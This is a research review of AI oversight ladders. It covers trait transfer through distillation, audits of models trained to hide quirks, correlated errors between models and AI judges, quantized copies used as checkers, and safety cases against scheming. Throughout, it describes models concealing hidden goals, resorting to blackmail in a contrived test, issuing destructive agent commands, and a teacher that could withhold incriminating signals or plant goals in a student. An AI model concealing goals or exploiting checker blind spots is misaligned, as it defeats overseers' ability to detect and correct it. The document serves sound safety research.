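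Other inputs give the same direction. The shortfall is always 0.2 × x₁, so the change in w₁ is 0.1 × 0.2 × x₁², which can't be negative because x₁ is squared. The general proof rests on the same principle. Without a common starting point, imitation can push a student in either direction. If the student had started with weights of 3 and 0.5, its output would have been 4.5, which is too high, and training would have lowered its first weight.

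The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves, but not how far. If x₁ is zero, nothing passes on, and real training takes many steps that aren't small. The theorem also doesn't exactly cover students like the Ministral models, which began as pruned versions of their parent. Such students share many weights with the teacher but not the same network, so they probably fall somewhere between a copy of the teacher and an unrelated model.

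### Transfer between different models

The theorem fitted Cloud and colleagues' finding that hidden traits largely failed to transfer between model families. This suggested that developers could protect a student from them by using a different base model from the teacher's, but several results from 2026 weaken that conclusion.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They trained small models from the Pythia and OLMo families as teachers that preferred an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated, under many settings. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

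| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

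All rows but the last compare Pythia models with each other. Every kind of pair produced more high-scoring students than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require shared initial weights. Sharing them helps a great deal in Pythia, where the effect between unrelated models is tiny. But in OLMo, models that shared only their initial weights did no better than models that shared neither initial weights nor training text.

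Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The students wrote their own continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed even between models with different initial weights, data order or training text, and pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that, although the text the students trained on never mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the teacher ranked words for it among its ten likeliest next tokens over a hundred times as often as the untrained model did. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

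The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. This is encouraging for oversight ladders, where distillation usually runs from large models to small ones, but the result covers only one small model and one preference.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer between model families through ordinary text. Their teacher was a Gemma 3 model instructed to favour a person or institution. It wrote short answers to general questions, and filters removed any answer that seemed to refer to that person or institution. After training on the remaining answers, Qwen3-14B showed the preference 96% of the time for Ronald Reagan and 12% for Catholicism. Llama-3.1-8B showed it 74% and 40% of the time, and the controls scored 0%. Ordinary text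 can carry far more indirect associations than a list of numbers, and the filters may have missed some. If so, the result is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, but developers distil from ordinary text and would have the same trouble filtering it.

The most realistic example comes from a commercial model. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before its chat training and trained it on 10,000 answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has different starting weights. The smaller model picked up the larger one's habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. When it was trained instead on answers from other developers' models to the same prompts, its scores moved towards those models' scores.

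About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Removing those prompts had almost no effect on the date confusion, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with another model's eliminated it. Blackmail followed the same pattern when the researchers removed the roughly 5% of prompts that involved role-play, or kept them and replaced the answers. The researchers suggest that students can learn a behaviour from milder versions elsewhere in the data when the clearest examples are missing. Because the teacher and student had different starting weights, they regard this as evidence against subliminal learning in its original sense. A third trait, emotional outbursts after repeated criticism, depended little on the teacher, so students don't necessarily inherit every trait from their teacher.

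### Unsafe habits and long chains

Students can inherit unsafe behaviour as well as harmless preferences, such as a fondness for owls. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the safety behaviour of a Llama and a Qwen model by altering their internal signals, then trained students on harmless data from them. The students inherited the weakness, in different patterns for the two model families. A student therefore needs its own safety tests even if it trained only on data that looks harmless.

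Dispositions that appear only under certain conditions are the greater concern, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents acquired their teacher's preference for destructive commands even after filters had removed the destructive examples. Another teacher was destructive mainly when a trigger phrase was present, and its students did not inherit this behavior. Their rates of destructive behavior changed by at most one percentage point. According to the paper, this teacher's habit may simply have been weaker. Results also varied greatly between training runs, and deleting a single example out of 1,200 raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. Draganov and colleagues did transfer some trigger-dependent preferences, so a developer can't rely on distillation to keep them out of the student.

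A trait can persist down a ladder of models built by repeated distillation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed one harmless trait in Qwen2.5-7B through ten generations, with each student teaching the next. The trait dropped sharply at the first step and then declined only slowly. If the trend continued, its internal trace would still be at 51% of the first teacher's level after 30 generations and 45% after 100. Every student started from the same base model, which the theorem suggests is the most favourable case for transfer. A chain of progressively smaller models might lose the trait faster, but adding generations doesn't look like a reliable way to remove it.

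### Students that reveal a secret

Inheritance can be useful if a student learns what its teacher conceals without also learning to conceal it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested this possibility in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. An earlier Redwood essay, *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, had rated such methods "mildly to moderately promising", partly because distillation costs much less than the training it copies.

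Their teachers came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden quirks for auditors to find. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B with one of 14 quirks. One flattered its users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third faked solutions to impossible programming tasks. The models were first trained on invented documents describing an AI with the quirk, and then trained not to admit it.

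Prasanna and colleagues collected each teacher's answers to ordinary chat requests. The student was the original Llama-3.3-70B, without any quirk, and it learned to match the probabilities of the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at every step. The researchers then asked both models 50 questions, such as what made them different from other assistants, and collected four answers to each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer admitted the quirk. The researchers repeated the test with three standing instructions that pressed the model to disclose its goals, each with a different degree of force.

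| Instruction | Teachers that admitted the quirk | Students that admitted the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages disclosure | 7% | 40% |
| Most direct | 22% | 65% |

These figures are shares of answers, averaged over the 14 quirks. The comparison somewhat favours the students, because their figures are the highest from any checkpoint (a version saved during training), while each teacher was tested only once. Prasanna and colleagues report that the result holds under other ways of choosing the checkpoint, and a laboratory could also audit every checkpoint.

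For some quirks, the students' admissions rose early in training and then fell. The proposed explanation is that a student learns the quirk first and learns to conceal it later. The decline largely disappeared when the teachers had quirks but no training in concealment, which supports this explanation. The explanation also implies that a student that imitates its teacher more closely can be less useful for revealing the teacher's quirk.

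Students might falsely admit to quirks under pressure, so the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no quirk. For 12 of the 14 quirks, its student admitted to the quirk at most 1.5% of the time at any checkpoint. Admission rates for the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, reached 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those quirks. Distillation contributed little to these false admissions, because the untrained student already made many of them.

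An auditor's task is harder when it doesn't know what to look for. Given three answers under the most direct instruction, an AI auditor identified at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers. With 20 answers, the gap narrowed to 87% with students and 80% with teachers. With 50 answers, the auditor got more detail from teachers, describing the quirk exactly in 62% of trials, compared with 49% for students. False alarms were common. With 50 answers from the student of the quirk-free teacher, the auditor correctly found no hidden goal in only 18% of trials. It usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged.

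The students don't seem to have worked out the quirks from visible examples. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on, a pattern that can't appear in training data made of single replies. Its students still admitted the quirk over 80% of the time under the most direct instruction, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. In a separate test with text alone, removing every reply that displayed a quirk didn't significantly change the admission rates. This matters because a capable misaligned model might misbehave so rarely that its ordinary outputs contain no examples.

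### When the student stays silent

The result was much weaker with a smaller student. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, admitted the quirks only 18% of the time under the most direct instruction, below the teachers' 22%. Prasanna and colleagues put this down to its different base model, in line with Cloud and colleagues. As a check, they used Llama-3.1-70B as the student. It shares the teachers' pretrained base but had different later training, and its admission rate reached 63%.

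However, the 70-billion-parameter student that succeeded was also as large as its teacher, and the student that failed differed from its teacher in both size and base, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. This is the most important comparison for oversight ladders, and it would require a small student closely related to a large teacher, perhaps one pruned from it. The admission rates also can't show whether the 8-billion-parameter students hadn't inherited the quirks or had them without admitting it.

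A second set of AuditBench teachers, trained to conceal their quirks with a method called KTO, gave similarly weak results. The teachers admitted their quirks 0.3% of the time and their students 7%. These teachers may have a stronger habit of hiding, or the training may have damaged their ability to report the quirk, so that they still acted on it but had no accessible knowledge of it to pass on. A tool that translates a model's internal state into words identified the quirk 32–41% of the time in the first set of teachers and 5–6% in the second. This favours the damage explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

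The same tool's success rate on the first set of teachers correlated strongly with how often their students confessed (0.89 under the most direct instruction). Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that distillation might therefore help no more than reading the teacher's internal state directly.

The original proposal was to distil a suspect model into an unrelated weaker one. The current, narrower proposal is to distil it into its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, because the two share a base. But an earlier checkpoint of a very capable model may already have some of the skills needed to fool an audit.

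### Keeping the skill and losing the trait

A developer may instead want the teacher's abilities without its tendencies. In their second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on answers from a Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics. They instructed the teacher to have a favourite animal (an owl, a wolf or an elephant) as a harmless substitute for misalignment. The training data was 40% olympiad problems and 60% ordinary chat, because mathematics alone didn't transmit much of the preference. They filtered out any answer that named the animal or seemed to allude to it.

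The student's preference for the animal reached 34% after training on 16,000 different examples once each, but only 2% after the same amount of training on 1,000 examples used 16 times each. The student trained on repeated examples kept its gain in mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues think that a student that sees the same texts repeatedly memorizes their wording rather than absorbing the faint pattern they share.

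They also tried rewording the training data:

| Method | Preference for the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34% | 77% |
| Reword the questions | 22% | 78% |
| Reword the answers in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Reword each answer in one pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewording the answers removes the preference but damages the reasoning the student was meant to learn. Inoculation prompting instead includes an instruction during training saying that the student loves owls, then removes it afterward, so that the student associates the preference with the instruction. This worked well only when the instruction named the preference precisely, so it can't be used against misalignment that nobody has identified.

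Repeating fewer examples is more attractive because it requires no such knowledge, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also links more distinct examples to stronger transfer. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments with the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred texts used repeatedly produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. The difference may arise because probabilities contain much more information about the teacher than the text alone. If so, the method would fail in distillation that matches probabilities, which developers use to make many of their small models.

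The animal preference passed easily from Qwen to Llama, while complex secrets hardly transferred to a student with a different base model. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that simple traits transfer between model families more easily. An unrelated student may then provide less evidence about a teacher's complicated goals but still inherit its simpler tendencies.

### The two-outcome argument

Prasanna and colleagues combine these two uses in an argument they call the distillation double bind. A developer has a powerful model that may be misaligned and can pass any audit, and distils it into a weaker student. If the misalignment transfers, the student should be worse at hiding it, and auditing the student provides evidence about the teacher. If the misalignment doesn't transfer, the developer gets a benign model with some of the teacher's skills.

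| What the student inherits | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, but not the ability to hide it | Evidence about the teacher |
| Skills, but not misalignment | A more capable benign model |
| Misalignment and the ability to hide it | A misaligned model that passes its audit |
| Very little | A benign model that is no more useful than before |

The third outcome avoids the dilemma, as Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge. It is also the most dangerous, because the developer may use such a student to monitor its own teacher. The fourth is harmless, but the developer gains nothing from the effort.

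The last three outcomes all produce a clean audit. A skill test can identify the fourth, but to tell a benign student from one that is hiding something, the developer has to assume that a model this weak couldn't fool the audit. That assumption becomes less safe as distillation becomes more successful, because the skills the developer wants to transfer may overlap with those needed for hiding.

The first outcome also depends on a confession being good evidence against the teacher. When a reader of the argument published by Redwood Research asked whether an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student, the reply was that this seemed pretty unlikely. The result from the quirk-free teacher supports that reply for specific quirks, but the auditor's many false alarms suggest that a vague confession is weak evidence.

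Prasanna and colleagues tested the two uses separately and didn't test the claim that at least one of them will work. That would require a teacher that passes audits by using real skills, such as recognizing when it is being tested, and no available model does this reliably. The AuditBench teachers had only learned not to confess. The experiments therefore show that a habit of concealment can transfer more slowly than the secret itself, but not whether the skills behind strategic deception would also transfer more slowly. They also didn't include models that reason before answering, or a teacher that deliberately controls what its outputs transmit. Such a teacher could withhold incriminating signals from one student and plant its goals in another.

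## Do a model and its degraded copy make the same mistakes?

An overseer can catch a model's mistake only if the overseer gets the same question right. Distilled students share some of their teachers' errors even though they are separate networks. A degraded copy starts from the original's weights, so its errors should overlap with the original's even more. The effect on oversight depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap.

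### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose a strong model and its checker both read a list of false claims. If both accept the same one, that is a false agreement, and nothing alerts the developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens from three numbers:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

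Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula rearranges the usual definition of correlation, which is the overlap in excess of p₁p₂ divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

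If the original accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 15%, the first term is 0.015 and the square root is about 0.107. The result then depends entirely on ρ:

| Error correlation | Both accept | Original's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 0.26 | 4.3% | 57% |
| 0.36 | 5.4% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 0.79 | 10.0% | 0% |

The last column gives the share of the original's errors on which the checker disagrees, calculated as 1 − (false agreement / p₁). The highest correlation these error rates allow is 0.79. At that correlation, the checker accepts every false claim that the original accepts, although it still rejects 85% of false claims overall.

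### Why a different family helps so little

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets. The researchers read its verdicts from its probability of answering "yes" and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal signals.

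With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was again higher within families (0.42 against 0.35), but false agreement was slightly lower (8.4% against 8.9%). False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether a pair shares a family doesn't help much to predict its rate.

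Part of this came from the choice of models. Two of the families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rates of the cross-family pairs. The difference in correlation remained without them. Pairing across families then lowered false agreement by about one point with one type of probe and not at all with the other, and the one-point reduction wasn't statistically reliable among models of similar size.

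Under this formula, a checker's accuracy can matter more than its diversity. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 5.4% to 4.3%. Lowering the checker's error rate from 15% to 10% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces false agreement to 4.2%. A developer who replaces an accurate checker with a less related but weaker one can therefore increase false agreement.

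Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the models' own verdicts with probes. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, mostly because the probes were more accurate, which lowered the chance term from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term barely changed (4.0% to 3.7%), so the probes' errors were no more independent than those in the models' own verdicts.

This lesson does not apply to degraded copies, because correlation is the bigger problem when the checker is closely related to the original. The models in the study were trained separately, and chance overlap made up about half of their false agreement. At a correlation of 0.70, chance contributes only 1.5 of the 9.0 points of false agreement in the example, and cutting the checker's error rate to 10% would still leave false agreement at 7.3%. The study also used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors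 may correlate more when one model checks another's output.

A developer can prove that two models share some errors, without an answer key, by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, typically 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2–11%. In most of the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, the check can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. A copy that shares the original's misconceptions would probably produce many errors of this kind.

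### Better models make more similar errors

Separately trained models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. One pair of models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

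*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend in 130 models. More capable models were more similar to others of about the same strength, even when compared only with models from different developers. The paper's similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so two models that split 51–49 in opposite directions count as similar, although their top answers differ.

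Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide more recent figures for models that act as judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To show what such a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges:

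effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. A model and a copy with a correlation of 0.70 would count as about 1.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. Pairwise correlations can also understate how often larger groups fail together. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that whole sets of models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied.

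Hossain and colleagues' results for mixed pairs are the most relevant to an oversight ladder. When they paired a leading commercial model with a small, separately trained one, the error correlation averaged only 0.07. The commercial judges were 89% accurate on average and the small ones 66%. With those averages, the false-agreement formula suggests that a small judge would expose about 57% of a commercial model's errors, compared with about 50% for another commercial judge. The small judge would also raise more false alarms, wrongly objecting to about 29% of all decisions, compared with about 6% for the commercial judge.

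Whether a more diverse panel is more accurate depends on the task. On general preference questions, a majority vote of the three commercial judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On safety questions, the three commercial judges averaged only 71%, and the mixed panel did better than the commercial panel, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues didn't test a degraded copy, but it would have to stop resembling the original for the correlation to fall near 0.07.

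### Judges and teachers that resemble the model they oversee

Shared errors also distort the scores AI judges give. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked correct answers wrong when they had missed the question. An intermediate overseer is usually less accurate than the model it oversees, so it would mark down some of the stronger model's correct answers and still accept the errors they share.

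The bias extends to models that resemble the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike*, nine judges graded open-ended answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

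Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is hard to establish because a judge that can't solve a problem is likely to produce a wrong answer and then fail to see that it is wrong. It would then pick its own wrong answers even if it had no tendency to favour them as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

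*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges preferred text from their own model family, even after adjusting for quality. It also cites work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If predictability is the cause, a lightly degraded copy should have nearly the same preference as the original, because it gives the original's text nearly the same probabilities. For oversight, it may not matter much whether the cause is real self-preference or shared ignorance, since the copy would approve the bad answer in both cases.

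Similarity also limits what a supervisor can teach. *Great Models Think Alike* repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks. Students improved more when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their supervisors scored 79.2%.

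To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also trained each student on correct answers, then looked at the questions that this version still got wrong but the weak supervisor got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. The evidence that similarity limits these gains is only correlational, though, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

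### One model at two precisions

Khan and T tested directly whether a degraded copy can reveal its original's errors. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and 8,398 multiple-choice questions on science, general academic knowledge and common sense. An 8-bit copy stood in for the original and answered each question. A second copy, rounded to between 3 and 6 bits, then read the same question.

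Khan and T's best measure of disagreement was 1 minus the probability that the second copy gave to the first copy's answer. If the 8-bit copy answered B and the lower-bit copy gave B a probability of 36%, the score was 0.64. They chose the most useful combination of copy and measure on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They compared it with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is high when the probability is spread over several options and requires no extra computation. The table shows the AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one.

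| Error signal | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Same 8-bit copy, options reordered | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The lower-bit copy's disagreement with the 8-bit copy was no better at detecting errors than the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty. For the smaller model, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83, so the lower-bit copy mostly disagreed where the 8-bit copy already had high uncertainty. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.691, a real but tiny gain.

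Reordering the options worked better. Khan and T shifted every option by one position, asked the 8-bit copy again and checked how much probability it still gave its first answer. In one example, the model was 97% confident in a wrong answer about the characteristics of a developed country. The 6-bit copy assigned that answer 96% probability, but the 8-bit copy assigned it only 29% after the reordering. Changing the question can therefore expose an error that a copy with slightly changed weights repeats. This method used about a third more memory traffic than running the 6-bit copy, and it works only on multiple-choice questions.

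The signal did not seem specific to rounding. Khan and T added random noise, with the same average size as the 4-bit rounding error, to the smaller model's weights. The disagreement scores of three noisy copies had AUROCs from 0.531 to 0.649, compared with 0.550 for the 4-bit copy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also supports this. In compressed models, the share of top choices that change roughly equals the amount of probability that moves between words, and random noise reproduces that ratio to within 4%.

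A badly damaged copy can be misleading. At 3 bits, the smaller model's accuracy was 24.6%, about the same as guessing. Suppose such a copy assigns each of four options a probability of 25%. If the 8-bit copy assigns its answer 95%, the two differ by 70 points, but if it assigns 40%, they differ by 15. The disagreement is therefore largest on confident answers, which are the most likely to be right. One of Khan and T's measures, which compares all the option probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.410 at 3 bits, so a developer who used it to choose which answers to review would have done better by choosing at random.

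A separately trained second model can be much better at detecting a model's wrong answers than the model's own uncertainty is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how little probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, a model of about the same size from another developer, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. Across pairs, the AUROC was not clearly related to how much stronger the second model was.

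The models and questions differ from those behind Khan and T's result, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The second model was also at least as large as the first, whereas an intermediate overseer would be weaker than the model it checks. On some trivia tests, the first model's own uncertainty did better. Still, those differences alone can't easily explain an average gain of 0.14 on one test and almost no gain from a copy on another.

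### Too similar or too weak

A degraded copy still makes most of the original's errors when the damage is light, and it is a poor checker when the damage is heavy. Khan and T's figures show how quickly the first problem is replaced by the second as damage increases. The last column below follows from the accuracies and the shares of changed answers, because one model can be right where the other is wrong only if their answers differ.

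| Copy | Accuracy | Answers changed from 8 bits | Error correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% | 0.68 |
| 0.6B, 5 bits | 47.3% | 32.4% | 0.35 |
| 0.6B, 4 bits | 36.8% | 50.6% | about 0 |
| 1.7B, 6 bits | 67.6% | 9.8% | 0.78 |
| 1.7B, 5 bits | 65.1% | 18.5% | 0.59 |

The true correlations are higher if some of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit copy got 32.5% of the questions wrong, and the 6-bit copy changed 9.8% of the 8-bit copy's answers. Even if all those changes had been to wrong answers, the 6-bit copy would have changed only 30% of the mistakes. The smaller model's 4-bit copy changed far more of the mistakes, but it also changed half of all the answers and got only 37% of the questions right.

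Khan and T found no level of degradation that offered a good compromise. Across 14 rounded or noisy copies of the smaller model, the more answers a copy changed, the less reliably its disagreement with the original predicted errors (rank correlation −0.90). They tested only small models and plain rounding. Larger models tolerate rounding better, so the same trade-off would probably appear when they are rounded to fewer bits.

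*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared four larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with their quantized copies. It used kappa to measure whether a model and its copy were right and wrong on the same questions, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.5 to 0.88 on tests of science and common sense, even for 2-bit copies. It was close to 0 on a test where the models scored little better than guessing.

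These agreement values may be too low. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.8% on the science test, 11 points below the original, while Vicuna's 8-bit copy scored 10 points above its original. Rounding to 8 bits rarely changes scores that much, so the originals and copies may have been tested under different conditions. Agreement also changed little between the 8-bit and 3-bit copies, which suggests that rounding wasn't the main cause of disagreement.

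A low error correlation doesn't prove that a damaged copy has become independent, because the maximum possible correlation falls as the two error rates move apart. If the original accepts 10% of false claims and the copy accepts 40%, the correlation can't exceed 0.41, and at that value the copy repeats all of the original's errors. A developer who saw 0.41 might mistakenly conclude that the copy was about as independent as another model from the same family. It is safer to measure directly what share of the original's errors the copy exposes and how often it objects to correct answers.

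Older work on image classifiers suggests that this trade-off is a general feature of damaged networks. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) made variants of a trained network with dropout, with random noise and by moving its weights in random directions, then compared them with networks trained separately from different random starting weights. For each network, they plotted accuracy against how often its answers differed from the original's, adjusted for its error rate. The separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and difference than any of the variants.

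The gap was wider on harder problems and with more powerful networks. If language models follow the same pattern, the disadvantage of using a copy instead of a separately trained checker will grow as models improve. The convergence that Kim and colleagues found tends to reduce this disadvantage, because it makes separately trained checkers less independent too.

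## Can a degraded copy be trusted as an intermediate overseer?

A checker that shares the original's mistakes can miss errors by accident, but a misaligned one could also approve bad work on purpose. People who build oversight ladders try to rule out deliberate failure at the bottom by picking an overseer too weak to deceive them. If that overseer is a degraded copy of a strong model, they need to know whether the damage has removed its ability to deceive.

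### The argument from weakness

Developers have no reliable way to read a model's aims, so they test what it can do instead. For a degraded copy, the argument has four premises:

1. A model needs certain abilities to hide misalignment.
2. Damage removes those abilities.
3. Tests can show that they are gone.
4. People can trust a model that lacks them.

Deciding trust this way makes more capable models harder to trust, because it is harder to be sure that they couldn't be deceiving anyone. Even a perfectly aligned model can remain untrusted, because "trusted" describes how confident people are in the model rather than what the model is like.

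Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

If the factors are 20%, 10% and 50%, the risk is their product, 1%. Cutting the first factor to 1% lowers the risk to 0.05%. Balesni and colleagues would not base a safety case mainly on the second factor, because they think the science of showing that a model is aligned is too young. Damaging a model is meant to reduce the first factor, but it may leave the second unchanged, since the copy's tendencies come from the original.

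Instead of a degraded copy, developers can use an independently trained smaller model or an earlier checkpoint (a version of the original saved partway through training) as a weak overseer. The argument from weakness is not equally strong for all three.

### The abilities that deception needs

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. To scheme, a model must be able to realize that someone with opposing goals has power over whether it succeeds. It must also be able to devise and carry out a response, such as playing along for now or weakening the oversight.

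They also distinguish schemers by how much of the scheming an observer can see. Some models could scheme only by writing out their reasoning in plain language, some could disguise the reasoning in their output, and some could do it entirely in their internal signals. Many overseers give a one-word verdict, so they would have to do all their planning internally, which is harder, but nobody could read the plan.

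Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness here means knowing what it is and how people are using it. If the model lacks either, the safety case holds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates the case and breaks situational awareness into three parts. The model has to know facts about language models and their deployment, relate those facts to its objectives, and look for information about its current oversight.

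Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, doubt that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These accidents show that a single error can be disastrous if it enters a system at a critical point, but they don't show that deception is possible without stealth.

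An intermediate overseer is in such a position because its labels can shape the next model. So the premise about abilities is reasonable for deliberate deception, but a copy that has lost its refusals, or that shares the original's blind spots, can do harm without planning to.

### Whether damage removes them

No published study appears to have compared stealth and situational awareness in degraded copies and in smaller models of equal strength. Results on ordinary abilities suggest that degrading a model could easily fail to reduce either one. Jin and colleagues found that pruning harms recall of facts well before it harms the use of information in the prompt. If that pattern holds, a pruned copy would forget facts about language models and how companies deploy them before it lost the ability to connect such facts to a goal. An overseer's prompt often supplies the facts anyway. For example,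 a copy instructed to check another AI's work doesn't need to remember that AI companies use models as checkers.

Rounding to 3 bits is more promising because it harms reasoning as well as knowledge. But an ability that works less often isn't gone, as *Fewer Bits, More Tries* found with programming tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of working out a deceptive plan in each review, its chance of doing so at least once in 500 reviews is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

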